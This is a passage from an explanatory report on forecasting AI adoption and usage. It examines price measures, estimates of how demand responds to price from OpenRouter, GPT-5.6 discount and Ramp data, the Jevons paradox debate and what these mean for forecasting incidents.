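Two checks on uptake are too few to establish a typical error. Both uptake results exceeded the forecast, but by far less than the capability results did, as one would expect if organisations are slow to adopt new abilities. So a forecaster who learns that models have improved years ahead of schedule shouldn't move the uptake forecast forward by as many years.

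### Prediction from occupational exposure

When nobody has measured AI use, a forecaster can take occupational exposure as the baseline and expect more use where exposure scores are higher. Murugan and colleagues score countries by averaging the exposure scores of their occupations, weighted by employment. The scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

They then compared these scores with Microsoft's adoption estimates for the first quarter of 2026. Across countries, an exposure score 0.10 higher is associated with 203 more adopters per 1,000 working-age people. Exposure alone accounts for 61% of the variation in adoption.

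That slope is not a reliable forecast of how adoption will change as models improve, because it comes from comparing different countries at one moment. If better models raised American exposure by 0.05, the slope would imply about 100 more adopters per 1,000 people. But a country with 0.10 more exposure also tends to be richer and have more office workers, and a new model doesn't give a country the income or workforce of a richer one. Once Murugan and colleagues included income and the white-collar share of employment in their regressions, adding exposure hardly improved the prediction.

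Because each occupation's score is fixed, a country's exposure changes only when its people change jobs. Microsoft's adoption rate for the United States rose by 4.7 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. For the slope to explain that rise, American exposure would have had to increase by about 0.023, a tenth of the gap between Burundi and Luxembourg, in less than a year. The mix of American jobs changes much more slowly than that, so the rise must have come mostly from things the score leaves out, such as better products, lower prices or growing familiarity.

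Exposure also predicts adoption unevenly within a single country. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which main tasks they performed and which of those they used AI for. Depending on the scoring method, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Adoption in clerical jobs was lower than their exposure scores predicted, which Bick and colleagues suggest may reflect privacy rules, compliance and weaker technical skills. Adoption tended to be higher than predicted in jobs with a lot of autonomy.

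In most occupations, fewer than half the workers used AI. Two people with the same job and the same exposure score can therefore behave quite differently, and their behaviour may change over time. Workers with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks. If experience is the cause, workers will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if models, jobs and prices stay the same.

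Exposure scores may be more useful for setting the ceiling of a diffusion curve. One LEAP panelist used them this way, comparing the 2% of work hours then thought to be AI-assisted with a 2023 estimate that AI-powered software could speed up about half of all tasks, and concluded that growth would be explosive. But half is a high estimate of the ceiling, because Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of workers used AI. If exposed tasks took up half of all working time and 70% of workers used AI throughout them, the assisted share would be 35%. That is still almost twice the LEAP median for 2030, and it would rise if models learned to do more tasks or more workers adopted them.

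### When a fixed baseline is good enough

The best argument for a fixed-behaviour forecast is that it can work even when behaviour is changing, as long as next year's changes resemble last year's. If prices have been falling steadily and users have been responding steadily, the trend already includes their response, as it does in the generalised Bass model. Adding an elasticity then counts that response twice and makes the forecast worse, even if the elasticity is estimated accurately.

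A cut in API prices changes nothing for free users or subscribers, so many users have little reason to change their behaviour. Over a few months, extending the current trend in the number of these users may give the best forecast available. The same reasoning supports "no change" as a first guess for how often a model misbehaves, provided the model and its uses stay roughly the same.

The two uptake checks mildly support using a fixed baseline. The results were 16% and about 30% above the forecasts, while a poorly measured price response could easily be off by a factor of 1.5. A fixed baseline is also easy to test. The forecaster can make the forecast using only data available a year ago and compare it with what happened. A responsive forecast isn't ready to replace the fixed one unless it does better in this test.

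This defence is much stronger for the number of users than for how heavily they use AI. A forecast that counted Uber as one AI-using firm would have stayed correct, but the company's annual AI budget, which is a forecast of its own use, was too low. By the time Ramp published its figures for April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer had announced that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year.

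### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments' use of equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the numbers in those equations summarised people's decisions, which depend on the prices and rules they expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so it can also change the numbers, and a relation that has held for years can fail when a government relies on it to predict the policy's effects.

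One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for business investment. Firms hurry to invest if they expect the credit to end soon, but have no reason to if they expect it to last. An equation fitted to temporary credits would therefore mispredict the effect of a permanent one, even if it fitted past data perfectly.

The average number of AI requests per subscriber under a flat fee no longer applies if the provider starts billing by the token, even if the subscribers and their work stay the same. Two price cuts of the same size could also have very different effects, depending on whether users expect them to last. A company that expects a low price to last may rebuild its customer service around a model, while one that suspects the price is a promotion may just run a few extra jobs.

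That last example is also a problem for responsive forecasts, because an elasticity is fitted to past behaviour too. An elasticity estimated from a year of small price changes may fail when prices fall by 90%, or when the buyer is an automated agent instead of an employee. A forecast that replaces a fixed trend with an elasticity still assumes that users will respond to changes as they did in the past.

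Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints directly and derive their behaviour from those. For AI, that would mean estimating what each task is worth to a user, how much work it takes to check the output and what the alternatives are. Hardly anyone has such data. Neil Ericsson and John Irons also cast some doubt on how often the problem is serious in practice. They reviewed the economic literature in 1995 and found little evidence that Lucas's critique had mattered empirically.

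A reasonable compromise is to keep the trend and record the conditions that produced it: how fast prices were falling, how users paid, which models they could get and what safeguards applied. If one of these conditions changes by more than it did over the period the trend covers, the forecaster should stop relying on the baseline for the affected users. For example, a switch from flat fees to token billing would immediately invalidate the baseline for subscribers, but forecasters could still use it for people on free plans.

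## Choosing which price to use

A responsive forecast needs a measure of price, and the price of AI can fall, hold steady or rise over the same period, depending on the measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices, mostly from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, models already on sale got about 7% cheaper a year, while the average price of all models on sale rose about 7% a year. The price of a given level of capability fell about 40% a year over the same months.

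### Four measures

- **List price per token** is what a provider posts for a particular model.
- **Effective price** is what buyers actually pay per million tokens, after discounts and their choice of models.
- **Price at constant capability** is the price of a fixed level of performance, whichever model supplies it.
- **Price per completed task** is the total charge for one finished job, so it also depends on how many tokens the job takes.

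Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for a model that reviews documents, and each review takes 10,000 tokens. A year later the model still costs $10, but an equally capable one costs $2. The company moves half its tokens to the new model. It also sets both models to reason for longer, so each review now takes 20,000 tokens.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the original model | $10 | $10 | None |
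| Effective price | $10 | $6 | −40% |
| Price at constant capability | $10 | $2 | −80% |
| Price per completed review | 10 cents | 12 cents | +20% |

The longer reasoning may produce better reviews, so the last row may partly reflect a better product. Prices per task are directly comparable only if the task and the standard of work stay the same.

### List prices in 2026

List prices moved in both directions during 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of the mid-range model, Terra, fell by 20%, and the price of the top model, Sol, stayed the same. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* points out that the models were only three weeks old, whereas price cuts often come months after launch.

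Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output, and Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* reported that these introductory rates would double on 1 December. A company deciding in November whether to build a product on Carbon had good reason to plan on $4 and $20. But providers can postpone increases, so a forecaster should check a December bill or the current price page before entering the higher price in a data series.

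Even a confirmed list price may differ from what a particular user pays. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, and agents reread the same text many times. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor, while its cached input costs $0.40 per million instead of $1. For an agent that reads a million tokens, 900,000 of them cached, and writes 20,000, the bill falls 32%, from $2.90 to $1.96.

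Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 and $0.50 for short prompts, but Haiku's rates are five times higher once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Luna's rates rise by less, and only for even longer prompts. A forecaster who compares only headline prices would treat the two models as equally expensive for someone analysing long contracts.

### The effective price

Ramp's index of the effective price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Price cuts explain part of the fall. Businesses also moved to cheaper models, and some told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of expensive ones. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. If those models cost five times as much as the others, that shift alone would lower the effective price by 10%.

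The effective price is therefore useful for estimating revenue or budgets, but it is a poor measure of what caused use to change, because it partly depends on users' choices. A forecaster who treats the whole 41% as a price cut and then adds an adjustment for switching to cheaper models counts the switching twice.

### The price of a given capability

Zhu reports price changes as changes in the natural logarithm of the price, often called log points. They convert to percentages as follows:

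**Percentage change = (e^(change in log price) − 1) × 100**

Small log changes are close to percentage changes, so −0.07 is a fall of about 7%. Larger ones need to be converted, since −0.51 is a fall of 40%, not 51%.

The 7% comes from a matched-model index, which compares each model's price with its own price a month earlier. Such an index misses most of the improvement in value, because AI usually gets better through new models that cost about as much as the models they surpass. To include that improvement, Zhu estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and fitted this equation:

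**Log price = constant + β × capability + month effect**

The coefficient β is the increase in log price associated with one more unit of capability. The month effects measure how prices change when capability stays the same. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their capability also rose, which at β per unit would have added 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year.

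This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a 10% to a 59% annual fall. It also depends on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and models may have trained on the questions in six of them. With all ten benchmarks, Zhu's different methods give annual falls of 40% to 59%. Without those six, they give 29% to 32%. The ranking of models hardly changes, but a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another.

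The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when important new models entered the index, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Carrying the 40% forward to 2027 would assume that launches like those of 2025 resume.

The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* gave larger falls of 0.10 (10%) for existing models and 0.73 (52%) after adjusting for quality. Zhu revised them in November because the prices for August, the last month, had come from a different source. Models with prices in both July and August showed a median change of zero, so the apparent drop in August came from the change of source.

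Epoch AI's estimates are much higher. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. An update in September 2026 put the average since 2023 at 13-fold a year, a fall of 92%, based on the cost of answering a question, including all the tokens the model uses. In one example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of a given science score fell from $0.30 per question to $0.0004 in under 18 months, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is far above the average.

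Much of the gap between 40% and 92% arises because the two estimates cover different models. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each moment, whereas Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, including expensive ones. Pplware notes that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model, so they save less than Epoch AI's figure implies. A company that stays with one model gets only the cuts to that model's price, not the 13-fold drop available to those willing to switch.

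How quickly costs fall also depends on how new the capability is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that costs fall by 66% a quarter when models first reach a level of performance, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would reduce costs about 75-fold and 5-fold. For a capability that has just appeared in an expensive model, the 13-fold average therefore underestimates how fast costs fall at first and overestimates it later.

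### The price of a finished task

Zhu's August version also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models used more tokens. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month. The data therefore could not show whether a model's token use had changed, and the estimates were compatible with either a rise or a fall.

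Comparisons between models at one moment are more reliable, and they show how misleading token prices can be. Willison reproduces Artificial Analysis's figures for the cost of running its benchmark suite.

| Model | List price per million tokens (input, output) | Cost of the suite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2, $10 | $2,407 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $5,324 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $20 | $8,708 | 58 |
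| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10, $50 | $13,129 | 53 |

Astra and Fable had the same list price and the same score, but Fable cost about two and a half times as much to run. Opus was 60% cheaper per token than Astra but cost 64% more to run, and it also scored higher.

The average cost of a task can rise over time because people give AI harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose 3-fold to 18-fold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes rising costs per task to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. A forecaster who sees the average cost per task rise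 should therefore check whether the tasks have changed before concluding that AI has become more expensive.

### Costs outside the token price

What subscribers give up by sending another message depends on their plan's usage limit. *How should AI be priced* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes Anthropic's plans, which run from $20 to $200 a month and differ mainly in how much use they allow. A question to Opus can use several times as much of the allowance as one to Sonnet, a smaller model. Subscribers near the limit who ask Opus therefore give up several Sonnet questions later, while those who never reach the limit give up none.

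A price cut can therefore reach subscribers as a looser limit. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, it left subscription fees and quotas unchanged but charged fewer credits for using Luna. If the credit charge also fell by 80%, the same allowance would cover five times as much Luna use. That matters to a programmer who runs out every week, but not to someone who asks three questions a day. Providers can also tighten limits without changing the price, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have adjusted theirs as agents consume more tokens.

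Subscriptions can also cover API use that is billed by the token. Willison reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave subscribers paying at least $100 a month API credits equal to their subscription fees. Until those credits run out, API requests cost the subscriber nothing extra, regardless of the list price.

Users may also pay to reduce delay. OpenAI's Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. A job that takes ten minutes and costs $1 would take as little as four minutes and cost $2. At that speed, the user pays an extra dollar to save six minutes, or $10 per hour saved. That is worth paying if an engineer is waiting for the answer, but not if the job runs overnight.

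The largest cost is often the labour of checking the output. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Someone still has to find the mistakes. If the user checks every attempt and tries again after a failure, with the same chance of success each time, then:

**Cost per accepted result = (model charge + cost of waiting + cost of checking) ÷ share of attempts accepted**

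Suppose an attempt costs $3, checking it takes $20 of someone's time, nobody has to wait, and half the attempts are good enough. Each accepted result then costs $46. If the model becomes 90% cheaper, that cost falls by only 12%, to $40.60. Halving the checking time instead would lower it by $20, to $26.

### Matching the price to the decision

The right price for a forecast is the one that changes with the user's choice. A monthly fee can explain whether someone subscribes, but not how many messages they send.

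| Decision | Price to use |
|---|---|
| Send another message on a subscription | No money, but the user's time and any allowance that is running short |
| Take out or cancel a subscription | The monthly fee, compared with what the plan allows |
| Choose a model for a particular job | The cost of that job on each model, including cached text and retries |
| Hand a job over to AI | The cost per accepted result, compared with the cost of doing it without AI |
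| Start using a capability that was too expensive | The price at constant capability, if the user is free to switch models |
| Set next year's AI budget | The effective price, with an explicit assumption about which models staff will use |

The elasticity has to be based on the same price measure as the forecast. In the checking example, the token price falls by 90%, but the cost per accepted result falls by only 12%. With an elasticity of −0.5, use roughly triples if the elasticity describes how users respond to token prices, but rises by about 6% if it describes how they respond to the cost per accepted result.

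## Estimating how use responds to price

Even with the right measure of price, a forecaster can't get an elasticity just by comparing prices with use. According to Walker, in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026. Over the same period, the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14. For changes this large, the calculation uses logarithms:

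**Elasticity = ln(new use ÷ old use) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)**

That gives 5.79 ÷ −1.70, or about −3.4. If customers really responded that strongly, halving the price would multiply use by more than ten.

But over those 20 months models improved, OpenRouter gained customers, and agents overtook people as the main source of its tokens. Each change would have raised use even at constant prices. The average price also fell partly because customers chose cheaper models. Open-weight models now account for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26% of its spending.

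A raw elasticity can also change when the response to price hasn't. Suppose the true elasticity is −0.5, the price halves, and use triples for unrelated reasons. Use rises 4.2-fold in total, and the raw calculation gives −2.1. If the unrelated growth slows to 1.5-fold, the same calculation gives −1.1. OpenRouter's elasticity figures fell during 2026, from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and 1.2 early in the fourth, according to 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026). If those figures compare total tokens with the average price, the fall may only mean that other sources of growth slowed.

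Comparing different models at one moment, by contrast, usually underestimates how much price deters use, because better models both cost more and attract more use. If a $5 model and a $1 model each sell a billion tokens, the raw elasticity is zero, though the $5 model might lose most of its customers if it were no better than the $1 model. Sellers also cut prices when they are losing customers, which can make price cuts look ineffective. An estimate therefore needs price differences that are as unrelated as possible to quality or demand.

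### Comparing sellers of the same model

Open-weight models provide such differences, because several companies often sell access to the same model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter, each covering one provider's sales of one model. They fitted this equation:

**ln(tokens) = elasticity × ln(price) + terms for speed, delay and context length + fixed effects**

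Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fixed effects are separate constants for each date, model or provider that remove whatever stays the same within that group.

| What the fixed effects remove | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between dates | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Differences between dates and between models | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Anything affecting a model on a given date, and each provider's usual level of sales for that model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

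The estimate nearly doubles when the comparison is within models, which shows that quality differences between models had hidden much of the response to price. The last estimate measures only how far a provider's sales of a model rise above their usual level when its price falls relative to other providers' prices for the same model. Its 95% interval is roughly −0.7 to −1.5, so the true figure could be on either side of −1.

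Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's routing algorithm, which takes price into account when customers let it choose the provider. A price cut can therefore attract traffic without any customer noticing it. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, because sellers of closed models rarely change their prices. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed ones.

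A more basic limitation is that this is an own-price elasticity, so it counts customers whom a provider takes from its competitors. A forecast of total use needs the market elasticity, the response when prices change everywhere. The two are related as follows:

**Market elasticity = own-price elasticity + combined effect of rivals' prices**

Suppose one provider cuts its price by 1% and its sales rise by 1.1%. If its rivals then also cut their prices by 1% and win back 0.8%, the provider keeps a gain of 0.3%, and the market elasticity is −0.3. When products compete, a price cut by one takes sales from the others, so total use responds less to price than any one product's sales do. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimate.

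An elasticity of −1.1 is already low for sellers of an identical model. Many developers probably stay with a provider they trust or don't check prices every day. The estimate is therefore a rough upper limit on how strongly the market responds to price within days, but not over a year.

### Modelling the choice between models

A model of how customers choose can also cover closed models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) uses data from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely changed in that time, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, for 20 in all. Price changes within a product then accounted for 23% of the variation in prices, compared with 0.02% for individual models.

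Because of the grouping, a product's average price falls when its users move to a cheaper model within it, so the price partly reflects demand. Lisk therefore predicted prices from the number and quality of competing products and estimated how demand responds to the predicted part of the price. This works only if new competitors affect demand for a product solely through its price and its share of its group.

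The model is a nested logit. In effect, customers choose between open-weight models, proprietary models and neither, then pick a product within the group. The average own-price elasticity is about −0.78. When a product's price rises by 1%, use of another product in the same group rises by 0.126% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by only 0.008%. So anyone worried about people removing the safeguards from open-weight models has little reason to expect cheaper proprietary models to draw many users away from open-weight ones.

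Lisk also had to assume a market size, because OpenRouter's records don't cover people who use AI elsewhere or not at all. Lisk got the −0.78 by assuming the whole market is twice the use on OpenRouter.

| Assumed market, as a multiple of OpenRouter's use | Average own-price elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.10 |
| 2.0 | −0.78 |
| 2.5 | −1.21 |
| 3.0 | +0.75 (the model breaks down) |

The elasticity gets stronger if the assumed market is either smaller or somewhat larger, so it is not obvious which way to correct it. The difference between the groups is more reliable. Substitution within groups is about 13 times as strong as substitution between them at both 1.5 and 2.0, though the ratio becomes unstable at 2.5.

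The same equation implies a market elasticity for OpenRouter. If every price on the platform changes by the same percentage, the response of total use is:

**Price coefficient × share of the market outside OpenRouter = −0.211 × 0.5 ≈ −0.11**

Halving every price would then raise total use by only about 7%. This figure illustrates how much own-price and market elasticities can differ, but it is not a measurement. OpenRouter's weekly tokens tripled during the study, and the model assumes that the outside market tripled too. Because the model fixes the outside share at one half, we cannot tell from the data whether lower prices brought in new use.

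### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A large temporary discount offers a more direct test, because the timing of the price change is known. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes one that ran from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter customers got 50% off two OpenAI models, Luna and Terra, while the top model, Sol, stayed at full price. Combined with OpenAI's list-price cuts of 30 July, the discount reduced Luna to 10% of its original price on OpenRouter and Terra to 40%.

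| Model | Discount from 30 July | Daily tokens, compared with 8–26 July | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | −1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | −1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.11 times | Not applicable |

For Luna, the calculation is ln(13.8) ÷ ln(0.1), or −1.14. This assumes the full discount applied for all 19 days, but both models were only 50% off for the first three. It also attributes all of the growth to price, even though the models had launched on 9 July and the earlier period includes days when few developers had tried them.

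Sol launched on the same day and grew by 11% without a discount. If Luna and Terra would also have grown by 11% without their discounts, their elasticities are about −1.2 for Luna and −1.8 for Terra, after allowing for the smaller discount at the start.

Sol is an imperfect comparison, though. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells the GPT-5.6 models, and its *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) recommends Luna for high-volume work such as classification and customer-service automation. Companies may test a model for weeks before moving such work to it, so Luna might have grown faster than Sol later even at full price. OpenAI also made Sol faster in the API on the day it cut the other models' prices, but some of Sol's users may have left for the cheaper models.

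The best evidence that price mattered came on 17 August, when Sol got its own 50% discount and its use immediately jumped.

When the first discount ended on 15 August, the prices of Luna and Terra on OpenRouter doubled. OpenAI's list-price cuts remained, so Luna still cost 80% less than at launch and Terra 20% less. With an elasticity of −1.2, doubling Luna's price should have reduced its use by more than half. But over the next six days, the two models' combined daily tokens were 38% higher than their average during the discount. A forecaster with data from only these two periods would conclude that higher prices increase use.

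OpenRouter attributes most of the increase to a few very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the discount, about 32% used them at all afterwards, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Most customers therefore used the models less after the price rose, as one would expect, but a few increased their use enough to outweigh the decline. Six days is too short to tell whether those few stayed. Comparing averages could also hide a drop on 15 August if use had been climbing throughout the discount.

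Some of the new tokens on OpenRouter may have been existing use that moved from other services. AWS matched OpenAI's list-price cuts, but the extra 50% discount applied to purchases through OpenRouter. A company already running Luna on AWS could have roughly halved its bill by switching, and OpenRouter would have recorded the switch as growth.

Market shares alone can't show whether a model took use from competitors or added new use. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But shares always add up to 100%, so competitors would have lost share even if each had sold as many tokens as before.

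Two other figures in the same post allow a rough estimate of the growth in total tokens on OpenRouter. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled, while its share rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1% to 12.4%. If "nearly doubled" means 1.9 to 2 times as many, total tokens rose by about 9% to 15%. At the platform's average growth rate between January 2025 and September 2026, they would have risen by about 20% in the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods. Growth varies from week to week, so the discounts may still have increased total use, but these figures show no sign of it. The discounts are good evidence that developers will quickly move to a much cheaper model, but very weak evidence about the market elasticity.

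### The Jevons dispute

The title of OpenRouter's post refers to an argument that the English economist William Stanley Jevons made in *The Coal Question* (1865). He claimed that more efficient engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) recounts how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, revived the idea in January 2025, just after a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent technology shares down. Nadella predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as AI became cheaper.

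The Jevons paradox requires more than an increase in use, which happens at any negative elasticity. Spending is price times use, so it rises after a price cut only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) writes the condition as a derivative:

**Change in spending per unit change in price = use × (1 + elasticity)**

If the elasticity is below −1, for example −1.5, the right-hand side is negative and a lower price raises spending. If the elasticity is −0.5, the right-hand side is positive and a lower price reduces spending.

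The same threshold applies to total computing if prices fall only because each token takes less computing to produce. Demirer and colleagues analyse this case, with price equal to cost. In a price war, a provider might halve its price without becoming more efficient. Each token would then take as much computing as before, so total computing would rise at any negative elasticity.

People who think the paradox applies to AI can point to rising spending. In June 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an economist's warning that cheaper tokens were leading companies to spend more. On OpenRouter, token use rose 44-fold during 2026 and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to 聯合新聞網. Mint's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* gives the historical example of lighting, where efficiency has improved from about 0.06 lumens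 per watt for a Babylonian oil lamp to as much as 110 for a modern LED, and people have responded by lighting far more of the night.

The same article notes that such rebounds usually offset only part of the efficiency savings. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion for AI in the short run, because even its estimate of own-price elasticity is only slightly more negative than −1. *State of AI* also found inelastic demand overall, but some evidence of a Jevons effect for very cheap models.

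The sceptics have newer evidence from Ramp's customers. Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports that these customers' spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July 2026 but grew by only 1.5% across August and September, although they kept using more tokens. In November Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that the Jevons paradox had broken down over the previous two months. His explanation was that models had become good enough for much of the work that businesses give them, so a more capable model adds little once an existing one can do a task such as a company's accounts. But he also said that new models might restore the old pattern.

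In Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, notes that AI companies give discounts to customers who sign large contracts, and that these may lower prices without increasing use. A company that has already decided how much AI it needs may just pay less for the same amount.

Ramp's figures are less dramatic as elasticities. In October, price fell 21% and spending rose 1.65%, which gives a raw elasticity of −1.07. In the week ending 15 November, Ramp's customers used 27% more tokens than a month earlier and spent 12% more, which gives −1.9. October was therefore almost exactly at the threshold of −1, though it supposedly showed the paradox breaking, and a few weeks later the raw figure was well beyond that threshold.

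Neither number separates the effect of price from the effects of better models and new customers. Both were probably still raising use, so the response to price was probably weaker than the raw figures suggest. The sceptics therefore have the better case for the short run, but two months of flat spending can't show what happens over several years. Rising total spending can't show it either, because spending would also rise if better models attracted new work regardless of price.

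### Why the threshold doesn't apply to incidents

For someone forecasting harm, the Jevons dispute is about the wrong quantity. Investors care whether spending rises, and electricity planners care about computing. Incidents depend on use, and use rises after a price cut at any negative elasticity. This is what happens when the price halves:

| Market elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
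|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +15% | −43% |
| −0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| −1.0 | +100% | None |
| −1.5 | +183% | +41% |

If the elasticity is −0.5, halving the price increases use by 41% but cuts AI companies' revenue by 29%, so there is no Jevons paradox. If the incidence per use stays the same, there are also 41% more incidents, so a safety team would be wrong to infer from falling spending that risk exposure is falling too. Similarly, if each token needs half as much computing as before, a data centre that was full can handle 41% more use and still have 29% of its capacity free.

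However, token use may grow faster than incidents. Freedom Bunker reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts. If a price cut leads developers to give agents longer histories to reread, token use could double without the agents taking any more actions. An elasticity estimated from tokens can therefore be used to forecast growth in incidents only if actions or conversations grow at the same rate as tokens.

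### Short-run and long-run responses

All the estimates above come from daily or weekly data, but companies may take months to respond to a lower price. They have to notice it, test the model, change their software and sometimes renegotiate a contract. Demirer and colleagues point out that a small response to daily price changes is compatible with much greater use after several years of falling prices.

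A simple way to include the delay is to assume that users close a fixed fraction *k* of the remaining gap in each period:

**Elasticity after t periods = long-run elasticity × (1 − (1 − k)^t)**

Suppose, for illustration, that the long-run elasticity is −1 and users close 20% of the remaining gap each quarter. The elasticity is then −0.2 after one quarter, −0.59 after a year and −0.83 after two years. A researcher who studied only the first quarter would underestimate the long-run response by a factor of five.

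Temporary discounts can produce the opposite error. A developer with a million documents to classify may do the whole job while the model is cheap, so use rises sharply during the discount and drops afterwards. Total use of Luna and Terra didn't drop, so this probably wasn't the main reason for their growth, but it could explain why so many small customers left.

Over several years, the elasticity may change as models improve. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, divide the long-run response into greater use by existing users and the arrival of new users and new uses. Electricity, for example, first became popular for lighting, and people then found far larger uses for it, often many years later.

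They model customers who divide their spending between work done by AI and work done by humans. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily customers replace one with the other:

**AI's share of spending = a × p^(1−σ) ÷ ((1 − a) + a × p^(1−σ))**

Here *p* is the price of AI relative to human work, and *a* is the weight customers give to AI's output. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If σ is 0.5, AI is a poor substitute for human work, and its share of spending falls from 41% to 18%. If σ is 2, its share rises from 67% to 95%.

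Narayanan and Pace assume that σ rises as models improve, so a price cut that reduces spending on AI today could increase it a few years later. They didn't estimate σ from usage data, so forecasters can't get a numerical estimate from their model. It does give a reason to expect that an elasticity measured on 2025's AI models will understate how strongly use of much better ones responds to price.

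### A range to use when no estimate fits

Most forecasters won't have an elasticity estimated for their own users, price measure and period. For use billed by the token, the following estimates are a reasonable starting point.

| What the forecast covers | Weak response | Middle | Strong response | Use after the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use, within a few months | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 1.1 to 2.1 times |
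| Total use, after a year or more | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.4 to 2.8 times |
| One model, if its rivals keep their prices | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 | 1.7 to 3.7 times |

The range for total use within a few months runs from the market elasticity implied by Lisk's model, at the weak end, to Demirer and colleagues' own-price estimate, which the market elasticity shouldn't exceed in size. The middle value is a guess between them. The long-run figures are mostly judgement. They start from the short-run middle value because users have more options when they have more time, and they stop at −1.5 because the larger raw figures include growth that price didn't cause. The range for a single model comes from Lisk's main estimate and the GPT-5.6 discounts.

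The single-model range applies directly to a forecast for one provider but not to a forecast for society, because much of the use one model gains comes from other models.

If the baseline is a trend from a period of falling prices, the forecaster should apply the elasticity only to the difference between the expected price and the price that the trend assumes:

**Adjusted use = baseline use × (expected price ÷ price assumed by the trend)^elasticity**

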